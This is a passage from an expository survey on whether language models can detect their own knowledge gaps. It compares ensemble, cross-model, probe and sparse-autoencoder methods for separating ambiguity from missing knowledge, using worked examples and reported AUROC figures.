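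The meaning of the number also depends on what varies. Walha and colleagues describe a method by Hou and others (2024) that keeps the model fixed and varies clarifications of the question. Asked who has won the most World Series in baseball, a model could name a team (the New York Yankees) or a player (Yogi Berra). If it answers "which team?" and "which player?" consistently, all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the two readings. Hou and others therefore treat this disagreement as aleatoric and the entropy left within each clarified question as epistemic, the reverse of the usual labels. This scheme would mislabel the uncertainty in a fair coin toss as missing knowledge, because no clarification makes the toss predictable and all 0.69 nats of entropy would remain.

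Walha and colleagues refine the method by scoring how similar the answers are in meaning instead of sorting them into groups. They report better estimates of the aleatoric part and of the total, but this does not show that the remaining part measures missing knowledge. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that current uncertainty estimators perform well on unambiguous questions but close to chance on ambiguous ones. A good score on ordinary trivia is therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish a knowledge gap from an unclear question.

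### Five adapters on one base model

Nobody can keep a full set of plausible models with billions of parameters each, so researchers use cheaper substitutes. For the knowledge part of their three-part decomposition, Taparia and colleagues used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model whose original weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix $W$, an adapter learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the model computes with

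$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where the rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. Taparia and colleagues used a rank of 8 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of this rank has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million frozen ones.

For each model and dataset, they trained five adapters that differed only in random seed, each for one pass over the training questions. They scored knowledge gaps by the semantic entropy of the five models' greedy answers. On TriviaQA, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama 3 and 0.498 for the largest Gemma 3. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.598 for Llama 3 and 0.500 for Gemma.

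Taparia and colleagues suggest retrieving documents or adding training data when the score is high. Judging by the TriviaQA results, a system that followed this advice would be about as likely to retrieve documents for a question it answers correctly as for one it gets wrong.

Wrong answers are an imperfect measure of missing knowledge, but that alone is unlikely to explain the chance-level AUROC of 0.498 on TriviaQA. In the WikiProfile tests by Calderon and colleagues, 37% of the largest Gemma's failures involved facts it had not encoded. A detector that flagged exactly those facts would rank 37% of the failures above every success and the other 63% level with the successes, for an AUROC of about 0.68. TriviaQA covers different facts, but a good detector of missing knowledge would score 0.498 there only if almost none of Gemma's errors involved missing knowledge.

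A more likely explanation is that the adapters are too similar. All five share the base model's pretraining, so they share its knowledge gaps and learned errors. In standard LoRA training, $B$ starts at zero, so each adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model, and one pass over trivia questions teaches it little about facts that those questions don't cover. Two adapters will give different greedy answers mainly where the base model gave two answers almost equal probability. If all five agree on nearly every question, the score is zero for nearly every question, and the ties bring the AUROC close to 0.5. Taparia and colleagues do not report how often the adapters disagreed; that rate would help test this explanation.

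### Separately trained models

Models from different developers differ in much more than a random seed. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to look for confident errors. A 2025 NeurIPS paper, *Uncovering Confident Failures*, describes the same method in nearly the same words. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that near-copies of one model are poor comparisons because they tend to agree with the original even where it is wrong. The same argument applies to adapters on one base model.

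Hamidieh and colleagues sample answers from the model under test and from a set of comparison models, and rate the similarity of pairs of answers from 0 to 1. The model's own variation is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its own answers. The total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and the comparison models' answers. The cross-model score, which they call epistemic uncertainty, is the total minus the model's own variation.

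The table applies these definitions to the capital of Australia, with a similarity of 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones.

| Model under test | Comparison models | Own variation | Total | Cross-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | Always Canberra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Sydney | Always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra and Sydney equally often | Always Canberra | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
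| Always Canberra | Always Sydney | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The method works as intended when a model always answers Sydney and the others answer Canberra. But it also gives the maximum score to a model that always answers Canberra when the others are wrong. A model that sometimes answers Sydney and sometimes Canberra seems to lack knowledge that the others have, but its cross-model score is zero because the definition attributes all of its uncertainty to variation among its own answers.

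Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarization. They compared the total, computed from two answers by each model, with one model's own variation over ten answers, so both measures used ten answers. The total had the higher average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on every task. The largest gain, 0.15, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. In a further test on SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

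The cross-model score also caught errors that repeated sampling missed. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and selected the 5% of answers that varied least. Among these, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model scores than right ones.

By itself, however, the cross-model score did worse than the model's own variation on closed-book trivia. One measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the average error rate as a system answers more and more questions, starting with the least uncertain. Lower is better. On TriviaQA, the area was 0.254 for the model's own variation, 0.343 for the cross-model score and 0.208 for the total. On Natural Questions, the corresponding figures were 0.388, 0.484 and 0.323. Disagreement between models therefore adds useful information to repeated sampling but does not replace it.

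Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model score's AUROC was higher on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72) and lower where each model had its own strengths (-0.72). When strengths differ, a model may answer correctly, but its answer often differs from the wrong answers of models that don't know the fact. So even if a question has a single correct answer, a high score indicates only that at least one model is wrong, and that may not be the model being tested.

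### When different models share a gap

Different models often lack the same facts, partly because their developers train them on overlapping web text. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li found that recall of obscure facts depends heavily on model size, so models of similar size probably miss many of the same facts. Models that lack the same fact can still disagree if they guess differently.

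Suppose five models all lack a fact and guess independently. If ten answers are equally plausible, such as the years of the decade in which a bridge opened, the chance that all five agree is

$$10 \times 0.1^5 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. But if one guess is so natural that each model makes it 80% of the time, as "Brazil" might be for a footballer with a Portuguese name, all five make it with a probability of

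$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Disagreement between models should therefore detect missing knowledge of dates more reliably than missing knowledge of nationalities. It can also miss widespread misconceptions, because separately trained models can all learn the same false statement from the web.

Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be too low when models have similar pretraining data or share architectural biases. Their measure of overlap between models counts questions the models answer correctly, but estimating how much the method misses also requires knowing how often all five models give the same wrong answer.

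Johnson and colleagues found that an ensemble can badly underestimate its own error. They had eight separately trained image classifiers predict what share of human annotators would choose each label for ambiguous pictures. The disagreement among the classifiers implied an average squared error of 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. When they made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture, the actual error rose to 0.148, while the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014. The classifiers evidently shared most of their mistakes. These figures don't apply to language models, but language models could have the same problem, since models with similar designs may all fail to learn the same patterns.

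### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, made an early attempt to avoid this problem by comparing a small model with a much larger one. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the larger model is not, they call the small model's uncertainty epistemic. For example, many words can follow "Vänern is", but very few can follow "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a model that is uncertain after the second phrase probably lacks the fact that Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden.

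They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was, for example, between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token epistemic if the larger model's entropy was below about 0.2. For comparison, they used tokens on which both models were equally uncertain, and they left out the cases in between. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations, so the larger model would no longer be needed.

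When the small model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the stand-in was a 30-billion-parameter one, the probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. A probe trained on Wikipedia still reached 0.82 on computer code. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the stand-in, including the in-between cases lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%.

These results are strong, but the probe predicts whether a larger model will be confident, not whether the small model lacks a fact. The larger model could be confidently wrong, or it could be confident because it uses the preceding text better, not because it has stored more facts. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the LLaMA models on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training cutoff, so some of the details would have been too new for either model to have learned.

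The larger model also has gaps, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. If neither model knows where an obscure painter was born, both will be uncertain, and the method will treat the birthplace as inherently unpredictable. The labels are therefore least reliable for rare facts, which are the most likely to be missing. Replacing the larger model with a more knowledgeable one would reduce this problem, but the method would still miss the small model's confident errors because it considers only tokens on which the small model is uncertain.

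### Feeding answers back to the same model

Yadkori and others (2024) proposed a method that needs only one model. As Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, the method asks the model the same question repeatedly and adds its earlier answers to the later prompts. The assumption is that an earlier answer will sway a model more if the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

If a model knows that a coin is fair, learning that one toss landed heads should leave its prediction for the next toss at 50%. Now suppose a single model is undecided between two views of the painter, one giving Lyon 90% and the other giving it 10%. At first it assigns 50% to Lyon. If it then sees "Lyon" as an earlier answer and treats this as evidence, the first view becomes 90% likely, and the probability of Lyon rises to

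$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The mutual information between the first and second answers is 0.22 nats for the painter and zero for the coin. The painter's value is lower than the 0.37 nats from comparing the two views directly, because one answer gives only partial evidence about which view is right. Lin and colleagues report that Yadkori and others proved more generally that the mutual information between answers is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. This mutual information is zero when the answers are independent draws from a fixed and correct belief, so a rule that abstains at high values should be less likely to reject a question merely because it is ambiguous.

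A lower bound can confirm uncertainty but cannot rule it out. If a model always says Paris, its first answer never varies and the mutual information is zero. A high value can also mislead, since a model might repeat an answer because it appears in the prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues report gains over simpler measures of variation mainly on questions with several correct answers, and little benefit on standard questions with only one. Most tests of factual knowledge use questions with one correct answer.

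Ahdritz and colleagues tried a similar test on single tokens. They placed each of the small model's most likely next tokens in the prompt as a hint and measured how far the model's entropy fell. They first checked the idea on a model with about 100 million parameters, trained on invented yes-or-no questions. The first digit of each question marked whether its answer was fixed or redrawn at random each time. The trained model followed hints about fixed answers, whether right or wrong, and ignored hints about random ones.

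The results on real text were weaker. Measured against a larger model's confidence, the test had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy without hints. For Pythia models, it reached only 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy. How strongly a hint affects a model therefore depends on the model family as well as on what the model knows.

### Training on pairs of answers

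Johnson and colleagues instead train a model to learn how much a first answer should affect its second. For each question, the training data contain two independent correct responses, and the model predicts the second after seeing the first. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, which helps only if the student does not already know the answer. They measure the model's confidence in an answer $y$ as

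$$C(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid y, x)},$$

where the denominator is the probability of $y$ when the model has already seen $y$ as the first response.

For a fair coin, seeing heads changes nothing, so $C = 0.5/0.5 = 1$. For a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, where the model does not know which side, $C = 0.5/0.82 \approx 0.61$. The same two probabilities also give an estimate of how far the model's prediction is from the truth:

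$$\sqrt{0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5)} = 0.4.$$

This is exactly the distance from the model's 50% to the coin's true 90% or 10%.

The method depends on the model being calibrated for pairs of responses. Johnson and colleagues prove that, if it is, the share of answers given that the true source would never produce is at most the average of $1 - C$. On the harder version of the image task, their best paired model estimated an average squared error of 0.153, close to the actual 0.150.

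They also trained a language model with 19 million parameters to make statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". They controlled how often each digit appeared in training, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. They then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below $1 - C$, as the theory predicts. Filtering by $C$ also let the model give more answers with fewer errors than filtering by probability or by agreement between samples. In a calibrated model, $C$ should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it exceeded 10,000, mostly when the sampled response was malformed.

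Hamidieh and colleagues point out that this method's evaluation used only synthetic data, which is true of the language experiments. Ordinary web text seldom contains two independent answers to the same question, so someone would have to collect them. The method also helps little with questions that have one correct answer in one form. Both training responses to "What is the capital of Australia?" would be "Canberra", so the model would learn that the second response always repeats the first. The denominator would then be 1, and $C$ would equal the ordinary probability of the answer. If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.98, $C$ for that wrong answer would also be 0.98.

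### Asking a second model why the answers disagree

The text of several answers may contain clues that a numerical score discards. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Arthur Meighen and gave July as the month he took office, while others named Robert Borden and gave July as the month he left. The model apparently had the relevant facts, but the question didn't specify which part of the year.

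Their method collects ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if their entropy exceeds 0.89. A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then reads the ten answers and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. If it finds a gap, it also identifies the missing fact or concept. This assumes that the reasons for a disagreement are visible in the answers.

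To check the labels, Nan and colleagues clarified each question and asked it again. Clarification should reduce the variation in answers most when the question was ambiguous. On AmbigQA, a set of search questions that includes many ambiguous ones, the average entropy of Llama 3's answers fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous and by 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 42% and 30%. Entropy fell more for ambiguous questions, as expected, but the differences are modest. Some of the fall would probably occur without clarification, because Nan and colleagues selected questions whose first ten answers happened to vary a lot, and a second set of ten would tend to vary less. Asking the original questions again would measure this effect.

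Nan and colleagues also searched the web for each missing concept and added a passage about it to the prompt. On uncertain physics questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 30% to 72%, but Llama 3's only from 28% to 35%. GPT-4o's large gain suggests that the passages often supplied useful information. Comparing them with passages found by searching for the question itself would show whether identifying the missing concepts added anything.

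Even a correct diagnosis might not identify a fact missing from the weights, because Nan and colleagues define a knowledge gap as a failure "to retrieve or apply" the necessary information, which includes recall failures and mistakes in reasoning. Of the 40 physics and chemistry questions they examined by hand, the model still got 23 wrong when given the passage, usually because of faulty logic or errors in long calculations. They also acknowledge that they have no true labels to check the diagnoses against. The method never examines errors that the first model makes every time, because only questions with varied answers reach the second model.

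## Do a model's activations show that it lacks the knowledge?

Methods that compare a model's answers miss a knowledge gap when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Its activations may still differ from those that accompany correct answers. Researchers can read the activations as soon as the model has processed the question, which takes one run instead of the ten or so that semantic entropy often needs.

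### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, processes text in 32 layers. For each token it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, and every layer adds a value to each number. The list for the last token of a question can reflect all the text before it, so many researchers take the activations from there.

A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest versions. They average the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for questions that it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference between the averages gives a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. A new question with activations $h$ gets a score for its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint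 $\mu$ of the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations of (2.5, 4) is 0.5 past the midpoint in the direction of $w$, on the side of the right answers. Its second number makes no difference, because that number has the same average in both groups.

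In earlier work, Kadavath and others (2022) had models predict whether they knew the answer to a question, and found that the models largely could. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe their probe as similar to one from that work, which studied older proprietary models and was published without code.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information reflects what the model knows rather than, for instance, the topic of the question.

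Probes need labelled examples, but sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One published set for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features per layer. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}),$$

where $x$ is the original list of numbers, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. The penalty leaves most features at zero for any given input, and people can often describe what the active ones have in common.

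### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two Gemma 2 models complete statements about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

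These labels are based on the model's answers, so they can be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess some attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or fail to recall the attributes they asked about for an entity it does know. They wanted two reasonably distinct groups rather than a perfect classification.

They read the activations at the last token of each name. For every feature, they calculated the share of known entities and the share of unknown entities that activated it. The separation score for an "unknown" feature is the difference:

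$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active for 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones has a score of 0.85. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score for each type of entity and ranked features by their lowest score. A feature that scored 0.85 for players, films and songs but 0.2 for cities would rank below one that scored 0.6 for all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

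The most general features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma (2 billion parameters), the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top "known" feature was active for Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown feature was also active more often on 283 real song titles released after the models' training cutoff, which suggests that it doesn't just respond to odd strings of text.

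Steering showed that the features can affect what a model does. Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown feature made it decline almost all of them, while strengthening the known feature made it decline slightly fewer than it did without steering. In one example, the model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a fictitious player, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known feature.

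The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so this experiment does not show how much the features matter under normal conditions. In a more informative experiment, Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the unknown feature, and refusals became much rarer. They had found the feature with autoencoders trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

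The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them retrieve an entity's attributes from its name. In the smaller Gemma, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown feature reduced their attention even to known names, and strengthening the known feature increased it.

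The same steering also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, although the steering did not change what the weights stored about him. If the unknown feature became active for such a player by mistake, it could cause a recall failure that a detector based on the feature would misclassify as missing knowledge.

### The default "can't answer" response

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, declines to answer by default. They traced how its features influence one another on particular prompts and found a group of "can't answer" features that are active for any message in chat format unless other features suppress them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known entities and known answers suppress it.

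For example, a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays activates the known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball". The same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, leaves the group active, and the model outputs an apology saying there is no record of him. This default appears to come from chat training, because the same model outputs "pickleball" when it has to continue a sentence about Batkin's sport. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the chat version of the question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

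This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model can't produce the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model also declined to answer the question about him.

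Recognising Karpathy's name probably switched off the default and led the model to guess. This doesn't establish that the weights lacked his papers. Karpathy's work is well documented, so the model may have stored a title and failed to recall it.

The evidence also comes from a few prompts and from interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

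### Recognising a person without knowing the facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and accuracy on the same people. Brzezinka tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and asked them in Polish to say in one sentence who each person was. The people were 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

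The first column of results below shows how well a linear probe distinguished famous athletes from invented ones before the model answered. The other two show the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom a second model accepted all five sampled answers. The soft rule allowed omissions and cut-off sentences if the person's identity, sport and major achievements were right.

| Bielik model | Probe's AUROC, famous or invented | All five answers correct, strict rule | All five correct, soft rule |
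|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's activations separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet under the strict rule it did not give five correct answers about any famous athlete. Small models typically identified the athlete but then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict rule overstates the failures somewhat, because it also counted as failures any answers cut off at 64 tokens and any verdicts that the software could not read. But accuracy rose steeply with model size under both rules.

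The probe distinguished famous athletes such as Lewandowski from invented ones almost perfectly, but this task is too easy to show whether recognition improves with model size. Choosing the best layer doesn't fully explain the high scores, because probes trained on shuffled labels rarely scored above about 0.74 even at their best layer. The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so the invented names don't explain the result either. However, it also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91. The models presumably knew almost nothing about either group, so some of the signal seems to come from the form of the names.

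Brzezinka also tried a measure that needs no trained probe. It squares the activation $a_i$ of each neuron in a layer, divides by the total to get a share $p_i$, and adds up the squares of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Four equally active neurons have a concentration of 0.25, and a single active neuron has a concentration of 1. Brzezinka compared concentration with the entropy of the neurons' shares of activity, and the better of the two separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. Choosing the measure and the layer still required labels.

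The model has more chances to learn Lewandowski's name than any one fact about him, because every match report about him includes his name but only some say which titles he won. A familiarity score also applies to the person as a whole, so it is roughly the same for a question about his sport, which the model may answer correctly, as for one about his third club, which it may not.

A detector of familiarity can nevertheless look good at predicting errors. Take the 11-billion-parameter Bielik under the strict rule, with the famous and invented athletes combined. The 19 famous athletes with five correct answers are successes, and the other 23 famous athletes and all 42 invented ones are failures. Suppose the detector gives every invented name the same high score and every famous name the same low score. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is

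$$\frac{42 + 23/2}{42 + 23} \approx 0.82.$$

Among the famous athletes alone, where all the scores are equal, its AUROC is 0.5.

Brzezinka's own tests within the famous group gave inconsistent results. Under the soft rule, the probe separated athletes labelled right from those labelled wrong with an AUROC of 0.929 for the largest model, but only nine athletes were labelled wrong. The AUROC was 0.584 for the smallest model in a version of the test that split the athletes almost evenly between the two labels.

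Semantic entropy appeared to do better, detecting wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87 on the largest model. That figure covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so it is not comparable with the probe's results for famous athletes. Part of the score may come from detecting unfamiliar names rather than errors about familiar people.

The Bielik models almost never acted on the signal. In 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The prompts asked for one-sentence answers, which may have discouraged the models from declining but didn't rule it out. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined in all five samples for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference is probably due to how the developers trained the models to respond.

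Brzezinka's tests support the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that recognition works similarly for different types of entity. A probe trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost as well on either of the other two groups (0.985 to 0.998). Probes transferred between people and cities sometimes did much worse, scoring as low as 0.637. The prompts asked "who is" for people and "what is" for cities. When Brzezinka used one neutral wording for both, a probe trained on writers separated real from invented cities almost perfectly, but one trained on cities still reached only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers. A probe for familiarity can therefore depend on the wording of its training questions.

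### Whether uncertainty and error share features

If activations directly indicated errors, we could use them to catch the confident errors that repeated sampling misses. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in chat models, using only questions the model had tried to answer. The best feature in the small Gemma chat model predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature was active in passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

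Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate uncertainty from error. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and measured the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They classed the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active in one group than another, and suppressed some of each type to see what changed.

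| Type of feature | More active for | Number in Llama | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | Uncertain right answers than confident right ones | 700 | One feature alone cut accuracy by 10 points |
| Error only | Confident wrong answers than confident right ones | 255 | Usually almost none |
| Both | Both of the above | 102 | Suppressing 55 of them raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut entropy by 75% |

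The error-only features predicted correctness barely better than chance, although they should matter most for finding confident errors. Three "both" features from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 reached by the entropy of the model's four answer probabilities. On these questions, the selected features therefore predicted errors no better than the model's output did.

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model, but their classification of features is not very stable. When they split the answers at the median entropy instead of using the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features kept their label, and most of the others moved to the "both" group. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some would have passed by chance. The experiment is better evidence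 that these features contain little trace of confident errors than that the model has two separate mechanisms.

The suppression result is also a reason not to treat lower uncertainty as a sign of more knowledge. Llama's entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, but its accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%.

### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict errors on new kinds of question. For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained the probe on TriviaQA, then applied it to other question sets without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the questions, which a separate OpenAI model had converted to numbers. This classifier does not use the activations of the model under test. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

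| Test questions | Probe of activations | Classifier of question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries in which cities lie | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so much of what predicts errors within one dataset is visible in the questions. The probe did better on the other factual sets, so the activations seem to add information that carries over between topics. That information did not carry over to mathematics, where errors usually come from faulty reasoning rather than a missing fact.

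Familiarity could explain much of the probe's success on factual questions. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, the probe gave its highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers included one about A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A probe that responded to famous names would produce this pattern.

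Replies of "I don't know" had the lowest scores, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret as a sign that the direction also captures confidence. But they had counted these replies as wrong when they trained the probe, so the low scores are partly expected. They also trained a separate probe on each of the smaller datasets, and most of the directions were nearly at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction for knowing the answer.

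Probes can transfer poorly even within one subject. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, tested Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters on nine sets of medical questions. Probes trained on one set had an average AUROC of 0.624 on new questions from that set and 0.558 on the other sets. In one transfer, the AUROC was 0.38, so the probe tended to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. The results are noisy partly because a small Qwen model judged the answers and three of the sets had 10 or fewer errors among their 130 test questions.

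Training on eight medical sets and testing on the ninth raised the average to 0.627. Using only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in the activations, chosen for how consistently they separated right from wrong answers, raised it to 0.689. But using 250 numbers picked at random raised it to 0.677, so most of the gain came from giving the probe fewer numbers to overfit. Jafar and colleagues also tested probes on reading comprehension, where the average fell from 0.759 to 0.709 on new sets. The model was given the relevant passage in that task, so those errors are weak evidence about parametric knowledge. Probes trained on one task and tested on the other did no better than chance.

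Probes for unanswerable questions have a similar problem. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), they had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 within a dataset and transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems. But when the reason a question was unanswerable changed, the probes for four of six models failed a transfer test fixed in advance. A high score within one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a general signal of missing information.

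### Popularity or knowledge?

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe merely tracks popularity. They collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five models about each in Arabic and in English, sampling eight answers per question. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct. For three of the models, they then trained probes to separate known facts from those the model got wrong all eight times.

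The probes had AUROCs of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Popularity alone, measured by Wikipedia page views, reached at most 0.60, and question length alone at most 0.58, so the probes use more than these two properties. They would probably score lower in practice, because Aijaz and colleagues left out the facts that a model sometimes gets right, which are the hardest to classify.

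The LMEnt experiments showed that page views are only a rough measure of how well a model can know a subject. A probe could therefore predict better than page views by detecting how familiar the name is to the model, without detecting whether the model has stored the fact.

A probe might also rely on cues in the question's wording. Aijaz and colleagues checked for this by training a probe on the activations before the first layer, and it scored about 0.5. This check is weak because the last token of the prompt belongs to the chat format and is the same for every question. A classifier trained on the question text, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, would be a better comparison.

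Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are missing from the weights, not just hard to recall. They point out that 91% to 98% of the facts labelled unknown never produced a correct answer in eight samples. But a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time would still give no correct answers in eight samples about two-thirds of the time.

Their second argument is that the probe recognises these facts from the activations. But the probe was trained on labels based on the same eight answers, so it would succeed whether the model lacked the facts or consistently failed to recall them. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored some of these facts without being able to retrieve them, and say the gap is real for practical purposes either way.

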